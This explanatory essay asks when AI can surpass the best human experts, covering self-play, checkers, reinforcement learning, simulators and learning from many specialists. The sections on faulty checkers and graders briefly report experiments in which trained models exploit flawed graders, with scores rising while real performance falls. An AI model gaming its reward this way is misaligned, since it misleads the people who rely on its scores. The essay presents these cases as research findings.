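# When AI can surpass the best human experts: data made without human labour and fields too broad for one person

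## The claim, its terms and what counts as surpassing an expert

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as playing a board game, proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness. How well it does this varies widely between fields. Programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, while in other fields people still argue over whether a system matches a competent professional. One explanation, which is also a forecast, is that AI should surpass the best human experts soonest in fields where data can be made without human labour, fields too broad for one person to master, or both.

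The data condition is that the system can learn from examples that people don't have to make or check. Go meets this condition because its rules are simple enough for a computer to play millions of games against itself, score each one and learn from the results.

The breadth condition is that the field contains more knowledge than one person can master. For example, a patient with a rash, swollen joints, failing kidneys and an irregular heartbeat falls under dermatology, rheumatology, nephrology and cardiology. Each specialty takes years of training, so even the best cardiologist is an expert on only part of the case. Software can hold the literature of all four specialties, even if it is weaker than each specialist in their own field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists this kind of memory among the advantages that grow with computing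 power, since current models already memorise large parts of the internet and take in several books in seconds.

A field can meet one condition without the other. Go needs no human data but is narrow, while medicine is very broad but still gets much of its data from doctors. Formal mathematics arguably meets both. The advantage an AI gets from a field's breadth should be much smaller against a panel of specialists, where each question goes to the one who knows that area, than against a single person.

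### How a model learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers.

In imitation learning, training pushes the system to reproduce what people wrote or did. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, describes the most common case. A language model takes in text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability in similar contexts. The product is a base model, which does little except continue whatever text it receives. Developers usually go on to train it on demonstrations, where people have written out good answers, and this too is imitation. In symbols, imitation learning adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise

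$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word that a person put at position $t$. The human is inside the formula. A model that fitted it perfectly would write as its sources write, mistakes included.

In reinforcement learning, the system has no examples to copy. It makes an attempt $y$, the attempt receives a score $r(y)$, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The goal is to raise the average score, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)]$. No term in this average refers to what a person would have done, so whether the system can surpass experts depends on where $r$ comes from.

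Feedback can come from people, who rate the attempts, or from a checker (papers often say "verifier"), an automatic test of whether an attempt succeeded. The rules of Go are a checker, and so is a program that verifies each line of a formal proof, or the set of tests that a piece of software must pass. Checkers can be wrong. If the tests for a sorting program never include a list with repeated numbers, a program that deletes duplicates will pass (a false acceptance), and training will then reinforce the error.

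Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system's opponents or tasks come from copies of itself, so they get harder as the system improves. A simulator is a program that imitates part of the world so that a system can practise in it. A simulation of Go is exact because the game consists only of its rules. A simulated robot arm only approximates friction and wear, so a system can learn habits in simulation that fail on the real arm.

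Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned extensively from human Go games and still came to beat the best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still by training on self-play alone. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the two systems as a sign that human data is a lesser constraint than a system's design and the computation available to it. Go is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because it is only one board game and its results can be checked perfectly.

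### Why human performance need not be the ceiling

Bowman, then at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gave an early general statement that human performance on a task is not an upper bound on what language models can do. He offered two reasons.

One is volume. He estimates that language models train on over 10,000 times more text than a person ever encounters, which gives them more to memorise and perhaps to combine. This is close to the breadth condition, but it doesn't show that a model can combine what it has learned when a case requires it.

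The other reason is that developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate them. A reader can often pick the better of two summaries without being able to write either. Bowman compared this training to the techniques behind superhuman Go programs, and the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have since developed the argument much further.

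His evidence was modest, and he wrote only that models "can at least potentially" outperform people on many tasks. He cited work in which models predicted the next word of a text much better than humans, though nobody does this for a living. He also cited work in which people taught models to do a few simple tasks more accurately than they could themselves. He did not address whether a model can outperform all of its teachers through imitation alone, which some researchers call transcendence.

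In the training Bowman described, people still supplied the scores. That requires much less human involvement than writing out every answer, but in Go the scores don't come from people, so the phrase "human-free data" needs some care.

### Labour and judgement

Data can be made without human labour, without human judgement, or without either. Go positions require neither once somebody has written the rules and the learning program. Each further game uses computer time and electricity, and the rules determine who won.

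A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it helps to explain what the protein does. To determine a structure, laboratory staff must produce enough of the protein, purify it, work out how to prepare a sample and collect good data. Any of these steps can fail, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper that introduced Google DeepMind's structure predictor, reports that each structure takes months to years to determine. By then, scientists had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these results, has since passed 225,000 structures, according to *Conformational ensembles for protein structure prediction*,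 though that figure doesn't count distinct proteins.

Although the labour is enormous, the label on each example, the position of the atoms, comes from a measurement. Scientists make choices when they fit a model to the measured data, but nobody's opinion about how the chain should fold is used as the answer. A system that learns from these labels therefore doesn't inherit an expert's error rate. At CASP14, a contest for prediction methods, AlphaFold's predictions were compared with experimental structures rather than with a person's performance, and were competitive with those structures in a majority of cases.

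Outcome data is data whose labels come from what happened or what an instrument recorded. Medicine has both outcome data and data labelled by human judgement. A model trained to match a radiologist's reading of scans also learns to miss the tumours the radiologist missed. If the labels come from biopsies done a week later, the model can in principle pick up signs in the scans that the radiologist overlooked.

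Human records can also contain outcome data. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never worked out the laws of its motion. Brahe did the recording, but his entries depended on where Mars was, so a model that had to predict his next entry would do better the more accurately it predicted Mars, whatever Brahe believed. According to a note on the same page, language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, so the argument shows little more than that such learning is possible.

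Even data from an automatic checker usually depends on some human work. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists how developers improve their data today: they refine good internet text, pay experts for worked examples and build environments in which models practise. A model may make millions of attempts in an environment without a person looking at any of them, but somebody had to design the task and write the test.

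### Which human, and on what measure

"Superhuman" is a vague word. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four things it could mean: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than humanity's entire collective ability. For professional work the useful bars are slightly different. For the patient with four failing systems they would be:

- an average practitioner, say a typical hospital doctor who sees such patients;
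- the best expert, the strongest individual diagnostician anywhere;
- a panel of a dermatologist, a rheumatologist, a nephrologist and a cardiologist;
- an expert with tools and time, who can search the literature, order tests, think for a week and perhaps consult an AI system of her own.

Published scales set very different standards for performance. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks performance by percentile among adults who have the skill, so for English writing the comparison group includes only literate, fluent people. It rates breadth separately. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability across most mental tasks.) According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the upper levels begin at the 50th, 90th ("Expert") and 99th percentiles,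 and the top level requires outperforming all humans. In a profession of 100,000 people, 10,000 are at or above the 90th percentile, so a system can earn the "Expert" label and still be far below the best expert.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They limit those experts to the technology of 2010, because better tools keep raising what people can do. Without a limit like this, people could in theory match any system by building one like it first.

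Testing a system against the best expert is also hard. Twenty volunteers will seldom include the strongest person in the field, so a system that beats all twenty may still be worse than that person. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, consider requiring a system to reach the top human score in a sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability in AI models, asks testers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what their qualifications and fields were.

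The conditions of a comparison matter as much as the people in it. Burnell and colleagues want humans and systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They would also test an AI system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims of superhuman language understanding and found flaws in the tests that favoured systems over people or made the comparison unfair. It added that the reverse could not be claimed either.

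Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, is the usual measure, but it can mislead even when the count is correct. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* observes that GPT-4's high marks on the American bar exam do not show that it can practise law, because the exam is a good sign of legal ability only in humans, whose marks tend to go along with the other skills of the job. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from ability, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a system that costs as much as the expert today would cost a sixteenth as much in two years.

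Reliability means doing as well on the tenth try as on the first. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one task can give wildly different results. The worst case is how bad the system's errors are. Two readers of X-rays may both be right 95 times in 100, but one who occasionally misses a large tumour is more dangerous than one who misses hairline fractures.

### One contest, several verdicts

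Whether AI has surpassed human experts depends heavily on the standard used, as a mathematics contest shows. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, brought together about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts in eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a set of 300 very hard mathematics questions. OpenAI's model o4-mini-medium solved 22% of the same 23 problems.

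| Human bar | Problems solved | o4-mini-medium, at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team | 13% | ahead |
| Average team | 19% | ahead |
| Highest-scoring team | 26% | behind |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | behind |

With 23 problems, 22% is five and 26% is six, so the model and the best team differ by one problem. The bottom row overstates what a panel of humans could do, because the humans in effect had up to eight tries at a question while the model had one. The rows above it probably understate human ability, because none of the eight teams had an expert in all four of the advanced fields tested. Epoch AI settled on 20–30% as a fair human score for the contest. More time might have raised that score, since participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model needed about 5 to 20 minutes a problem. None of the human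 scores measures the best individual expert, since nobody competed alone.

Later models have scored far higher, so the contest doesn't show what current models can do, but its design is relevant to the breadth condition. FrontierMath covers fields from number theory to differential geometry, and no single person knows the frontier of all of them. The organisers wanted to compare reasoning, so they chose problems that needed less background or suited the experts taking part. This removed much of the model's advantage in knowledge. Epoch AI thought it very likely that AI systems were already superhuman on the full benchmark if that advantage was counted.

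## Theory: why practice with a checker is not limited by human skill

Suppose an opening position in Go has a winning move that looks like a beginner's mistake, and no expert played it in a thousand recorded games. In imitation learning, each of those games makes the program less likely to play the move. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so raising the probability of the moves experts chose lowers the probability of the one they didn't, whether or not it wins. In reinforcement learning, the program tries the move occasionally, wins more often when it does, and so becomes more likely to play it again.

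This works only if the score comes from the actual result. If strong players rated the program's moves as it made them, they would mark the winning move as an error and training would remove it. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), call such ratings "prejudgement" because the rater decides before seeing the consequences. They argue that relying on such ratings usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They propose using a grounded reward instead, which is a signal from the environment, such as the result of a game or a patient's resting heart rate.

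Even when human skill doesn't limit a system, it isn't guaranteed to surpass the best human experts. The system still has to find the winning move, and the checker has to recognise it.

### The improvement cycle

Practice with a checker repeats four steps:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. The checker accepts some attempts and rejects the rest.
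3. Training makes the accepted attempts more likely.
4. Once the model succeeds most of the time, it moves on to harder tasks.

Suppose a model writes 500 programs for one task, and five pass the tests. Training raises the probability of each step in those five, so next time perhaps 20 of 500 pass, and later 100. Nobody has to know how to write the program, as long as somebody can write the tests. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) credits most of the recent progress of leading language models to reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, with the gains clustered in mathematics with checkable answers, code with tests, and formal proof.

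The fourth step is there because a model learns most from tasks on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A common training method compares each attempt with the average of a small batch on the same task, so a batch in which every attempt gets the same score teaches nothing. With eight attempts, each succeeding with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed batch is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

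This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, but less than 8% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99.

In Go, self-play automatically supplies harder opponents. Other fields need another source of harder tasks, and a model that writes its own tends to stick to familiar kinds. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had language models write 1,000 tasks under each of several conditions, and measured variety with a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of task a set contains. Without any starting examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and two other models scored lower. A standard pool of 175 starting examples scored 20.0 by itself, and tasks generated from the whole pool scored 29.1. A small set of outside examples can therefore widen the range of tasks a model practises on.

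### Why search finds better moves than the network alone

A program that learns from its own play needs moves that are better than the ones it would already make, and in board games search provides them.

A Go program can use a network that takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Without search, the program would play the most probable move. Search lets it first follow many sequences of moves and replies and estimate the chance of winning from the positions it reaches. It spends more time on sequences that look promising, and averages the results for each first move.

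Say the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. After a few thousand continuations, the positions that follow A average a 45% chance of winning and those that follow B average 58%, so the program plays B. Training then shifts the network towards the result of the search by raising

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p_\theta(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. This has the same form as the imitation formula, but the example to copy comes from the program's own search instead of from a person. When the game ends, training also corrects the network's estimates of winning towards the actual result. The next search starts with better probabilities and better estimates, so it can find moves that the last one missed.

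A program that learns by playing itself still gets new information from the rules, which fix exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. Estimates of who will win are usually more reliable near the end of a game than forty moves earlier, and search uses the later estimates to guide the earlier choices. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Silver and Sutton describe its successor AlphaZero as improving with network size, amount of play and thinking time, to a "potentially unlimited" degree. They are extrapolating from a few board games with exact rules.

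Language models have rougher equivalents. A model can work through a problem at length before it answers, or produce many answers and have a checker choose among them. Either way, the final answer is often better than the model's first guess, and training the model on these answers improves its first guesses.

### Rare successes and faulty checkers

How often does a model have to succeed for the cycle to start? If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then the chance that $k$ attempts include at least one success is

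$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $k = 500$, this probability is 99.3%, so a model that fails 99 times in 100 will almost certainly produce at least one correct answer to learn from in 500 attempts.

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $f = 0.01$, 500 attempts contain on average five right answers and 495 wrong ones, and the checker accepts about five of the wrong ones. Only about half of the answers that training reinforces are correct, even though the checker rejects 99% of wrong answers and accepts every right one.

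| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 500 attempts | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Both columns get worse as tasks get harder, and the hardest tasks are the ones on which a system would have to outdo the best expert. In the bottom row, the model would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If $p$ is zero, no number of attempts helps.

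Real results can be worse than the table for two reasons. The first is that attempts by the same model are never fully independent. If the model lacks an idea the solution requires, all 500 attempts may fail. An average success rate of 1% could mean that half the tasks have a rate of 2% and the other half have a rate of zero, in which case extra attempts only help with the first half.

False acceptances also aren't random. If a particular trick gets past the checker every time, training reinforces the trick, and attempts that use it can replace genuine ones. A checker that works well on ordinary answers can therefore fail on answers that a long search has selected because they pass.

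Reddy M and Karmakar built a small test of this. The task was to find a short program, made from six operations such as adding one, doubling and squaring, that gives the same outputs as a hidden program. One checker ran each candidate on eight inputs and counted the matches. The other, a simple statistical model, scored each candidate by the operations it contained, without running it. Each checker chose the candidate it scored highest out of $N$. With one candidate, the chosen program got a 0.08 share of outputs right for both checkers. With 2,048 candidates, the checker that ran the programs reached 0.83. For the statistical checker, the share peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, while the scores it gave its chosen programs kept rising.

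In a larger version, with about ten billion possible programs, the quality of the statistical checker's picks levelled off instead of falling. Reddy M and Karmakar stress that these demonstrations are minimal, but the demonstrations show that more computing power can make a poor checker's results worse.

They also work out the cost of a checker that is only partly right, in an idealised case where its scores and the true quality of an answer follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The best-scoring of $N$ answers then has an expected quality of $\rho$ times what a perfect checker would achieve. To match a perfect checker with $N$ attempts, the imperfect one needs $N'$ attempts, where

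$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max\nolimits_{N'}] = \mathbb{E}[\max\nolimits_{N}]$$

and $\max_N$ is the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it takes close to 600 attempts to do as well as ten with a perfect checker. The idealised case didn't transfer well. When real language models acted as judges, the correlation was a poor guide to how much of the gain they captured.

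### Verifier's law

So practice works when checking is cheap, accurate and fast, and when the model succeeds at least occasionally. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns much the same conditions into a forecast. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

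- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, and not only passed or failed.

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. For some, checking is harder. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but would take years to test. A one-second test can check 86,400 attempts a day on one machine, while the diet trial produces one result after several years.

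People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. A competition problem is easy to mark with an answer key, and a program is quick to check once somebody has written good tests. The amount of advance work doesn't grow with the number of attempts.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that those benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, so there are few of them to compare with. Solving a benchmark is also a lower bar than surpassing the best expert, since people can already do many of the tasks.

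Taken literally, the law is also too broad. Anyone can check the factors of a very large number with one multiplication, and the factors exist, but a near miss doesn't show where to look next. A model that guessed would almost never succeed, so its training would never get started. Wei's fifth property excludes this case, because wrong factors can't be ranked. His narrower prediction is that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size, where each attempt has a measurable size and a slightly smaller one is progress. AlphaEvolve, a Google system which he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems like this.

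### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton apply the argument well beyond games and proofs. They divide recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games such as backgammon, Go and poker, which are closed problems with one exact reward, but it did not extend to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. In the era of human data, language models gained a wide range of abilities by imitating text, but lost the earlier systems' ability to discover things for themselves. In the era of experience, which they expect to begin soon, systems would combine the breadth of language models with learning from their own actions.

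Part of their case is that human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, the knowledge that can be extracted from it "is rapidly approaching a limit", because developers have used or soon will use most of the sources that could still improve a strong system. They also say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably" slowing, but they give no measurements. The trend would be hard to isolate because developers now mix imitation with reinforcement learning.

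Human data also has a limit that more text wouldn't remove, because it doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from three hundred years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results, but a system that only copied their reasoning would have kept giving the old explanations.

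Their example of a system already moving in this direction is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more with a proof checker. Outside mathematics, they suggest learning from quantities that already exist in the world, such as exam results, energy use, sales, error rates and the strength of a material. If a user asked a system to improve her fitness, the system would build a reward from her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It would then adjust the mix according to whether she said she was satisfied. This way, a little human feedback would guide a large amount of learning from the measurements alone.

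People can still supply this kind of data. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence. An expert's opinion of the recipe would not count. A system trained on tasters' reports could in principle learn to bake better than any pastry chef, even though every score came from a human. In the terms used earlier for protein structures, such data involves human labour but no expert judgement about how to do the task.

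Silver has since left Google DeepMind, where he led reinforcement learning, for Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded on the idea. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was incorporated in London in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026. Its stated aim is to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advised the company, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first funding round in Europe to date, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Quartz (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the other investors. The Deep Dive (2026) pointed out at the time that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap. Investors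 take the idea seriously, but their funding is little evidence of whether it works outside games and mathematics.

### A simulator contains only what its makers put in

When real experience is hard to obtain, developers often generate data with a program instead. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls this synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that such a program is small compared with the world, so a system trained on its data learns about a small world. For example, no simulator includes what another person is thinking.

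Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, adds that people are still the bottleneck because somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. A program can just as easily produce data that makes a model worse. To build a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, experts would first have to work out what data it needs. Javed asks who would generate the data if the engineers at the large AI companies all went on holiday.

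The interviewer raised a good counterexample: newer self-driving companies train their cars mostly in simulation. Javed asked in reply how many engineers it took to build the simulators, and how many times they had to correct them after a car met something unexpected on a real road. He wants systems to build and correct their own simulators.

His reply is a good reason not to call the data free of human labour. It is a much weaker reason to think the cars can't become better than the best human drivers, because the engineers have to supply facts about roads and physics but not driving skill. The cars are still limited by what the engineers leave out. If the simulation has no black ice, for example, a car won't learn to handle it there, however many billions of kilometres it drives.

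The criticism is based on what Javed and Sutton call the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They think faster computers don't remove the gap, since the world grows more complex as computing power grows, partly because it contains many other agents. A system much smaller than its world can only approximate it, so it should keep adjusting its approximation to the part of the world it is in. Current language models don't do this, since their parameters usually stay fixed once people start to use them.

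Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat an agent as a program that runs inside its environment, like a pattern of cells inside a much larger grid. The environment always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. They define a goal that rewards an agent for behaviour that grows more complex while staying predictable from its past experience, and show that an agent that stops learning does worse on it. The result depends on that choice of goal. An agent that only has to play perfect noughts and crosses can stop learning once it has mastered the game.

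*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models trained on different data converge on similar internal descriptions of the same underlying reality. If that is right, training across enough simulated worlds might teach a system the regularities they share with the real one, and the system could transfer to the real world without further learning. The two hypotheses differ on how much a system can learn from simulation, and neither has been settled.

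The size of the world matters less when a system is compared with human experts, because they are also far smaller than the world and also work with approximations. To surpass the best cardiologist, a system only needs better approximations on the task in question. However, the hypothesis suggests that a system trained once and then frozen could lose this lead as conditions change, for instance when a new drug alters how a disease develops.

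The objection is weakest in games and formal mathematics, where Sutton accepts that the rules are known. He is more doubtful about fields where a system has to learn how its world behaves and then plan with what it has learned. He says in the interview that there are no instances of this, though he allows that there may be a counterexample. His paper with Silver cites a fairly clear one, a program that mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system yet learns and plans in this way with abstractions it discovered for itself.

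### Goals that have no checker

Many important goals have no automatic test. Nobody can write a program that tests whether a novel is moving, or whether a research question is worth five years of work. Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play in language models and found them concentrated in fields with a checker. Without a checker, there is also no success rate to use in judging whether a task is too easy or too hard, which disrupts the choice of tasks.

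One substitute is to let the model label its own answers. Yu and colleagues trained two small mathematics models on such labels for several rounds. By the third round, the average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for one model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the other. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse, probably because errors in the labels accumulated.

Developers can also use another model as the grader, often with written criteria (a rubric). Yu and colleagues tested nine such graders on 150 items designed to expose preferences for longer answers, neater formatting and a more confident tone. Without criteria, the graders' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54; guessing between two answers would give 0.5. With criteria, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. Even the best grader was wrong on about one item in six, far above the 1% error rate that halved the value of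 accepted answers in the earlier example.

These graders reintroduce human judgement, because people write the criteria and the grading models learned what a good answer looks like from human text and preferences. If the criteria for a medical answer leave out a rare side effect, a system gets no credit for mentioning it.

However, a system graded by human judgement isn't necessarily limited to human skill. A grader who can reliably pick the better of two answers can keep improving a system without being able to write either answer, as with the two summaries earlier. The system can improve until the grader can no longer tell its best work from slightly worse work. That limit may be well above what the grader could produce, but it is lowest where a good answer looks wrong to everyone, like the Go move at the start.

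Updating a grader with some real results can improve the model trained against it. In a small experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, a model learned to write programs that scored well with a fixed grader, but its real performance fell by 90% while its scores rose. When the researchers ran 10% of the programs and updated the grader with the results, the model ended up with about six times the real performance of the one trained with the fixed grader. Such results arrive within seconds in programming but can take years in medicine. Silver and Sutton concede that even a drug designed with AI still has to go through trials that can't be completed overnight.

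## Theory: how one learner can outdo each of its teachers

In a field without a good checker, a model learns mostly by imitating people. It may score higher than any of them because it learns from many people who know different things and make different mistakes. The advantage should be largest where each person knows only a small part of the field.

### How much one person can learn

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that individual inventors master a shrinking share of what their work requires. Everyone starts life knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. Each generation therefore has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can study longer or learn a narrower field, and people with narrow fields have to work in teams. In one of Jones's examples,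 Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, and perhaps only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, knew how.

Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over the period, and rose in all 36 technical categories. The age at which people obtained their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he counted how often inventors who worked alone changed field between consecutive patents. The probability of a change fell by about 6% per decade.

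He also compared fields and found that patents building on a larger body of earlier patents tended to have bigger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But inventors got their first patent at about 29 in nearly every category. People in fields with more earlier work apparently learned a smaller part of the field rather than studying for longer.

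The inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, so the age figures are less certain than the others. Teams could have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication, but that wouldn't explain why people who worked alone changed fields less often. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a forum post that disputes the theory, lists similar trends in academic research, including older authors, larger teams and fewer people who contribute to several fields.

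Bowman's point about the volume of training text can be roughly quantified in working lives. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years will read 1.2 billion words. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes experiments with models trained on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, this is 750 billion words, or 625 such careers. A doctor who reads for two hours a day and sees patients for the rest would need 2,500 careers to read as much.

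### Why an exact copy can't beat the best teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a formal definition of outdoing one's teachers. Suppose $k$ experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ produced the training data. Each expert gives every possible answer $y$ to a question $x$ with some probability, and each answer earns a score. Let $R(f)$ be the average score of $f$ over a set of test questions. A model $\hat f$ trained on the experts' answers achieves transcendence if

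$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

A model achieves transcendence when it outperforms the best person in its training data. If the data comes from ordinary amateurs, the model can do this and still be far below the best expert in the world. Each person also has to answer the whole test, including questions outside their own field.

Zhang and colleagues first assume that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. A model with unlimited data then learns the average of the experts' probabilities,

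$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

and its score is the average of their scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it. If three doctors name the right diagnosis 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, a model that copies each of them equally often is right 70% of the time. Even unlimited data wouldn't raise that figure.

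But a model doesn't have to give each answer as often as its teachers did. Developers can set its temperature, a number that controls how much randomness goes into its answers. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned. Near zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer. Suppose two experts face a question with three possible answers, and each leans towards a different wrong one:

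| | Wrong answer 1 | Right answer | Wrong answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Second expert | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Each expert is right only 40% of the time. Averaging their answers keeps the right answer's probability at 40% but makes it more probable than either wrong answer. A model that always picks the most probable answer under this average is therefore right every time. Picking this answer works as a majority vote, which is more accurate than either expert here because the two make different mistakes.

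Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the model's most likely answer would beat the best expert. This can happen even with one teacher. If an expert knows the right answers but makes random mistakes one time in five, the right answer is still the most common one in the data, so at a low enough temperature the model gives it without the mistakes.

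A model can also outdo its teachers when they are specialists. Suppose ten specialists each answer perfectly in their own field and guess among four options everywhere else. On each question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the right answer has an average probability of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25$, or 32.5%, and each wrong answer has 22.5%. A model that picks the answer with the highest average probability gets every question right, while each specialist scores 32.5% overall if the fields are equally common.

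Real people rarely guess at random. If the nine outsiders share a misconception and give the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and each of the other options 20% of the time, that wrong answer wins the vote with 36%, against 28% for the right one.

### A test with chess

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models learned to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without a board or an explanation of the rules. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

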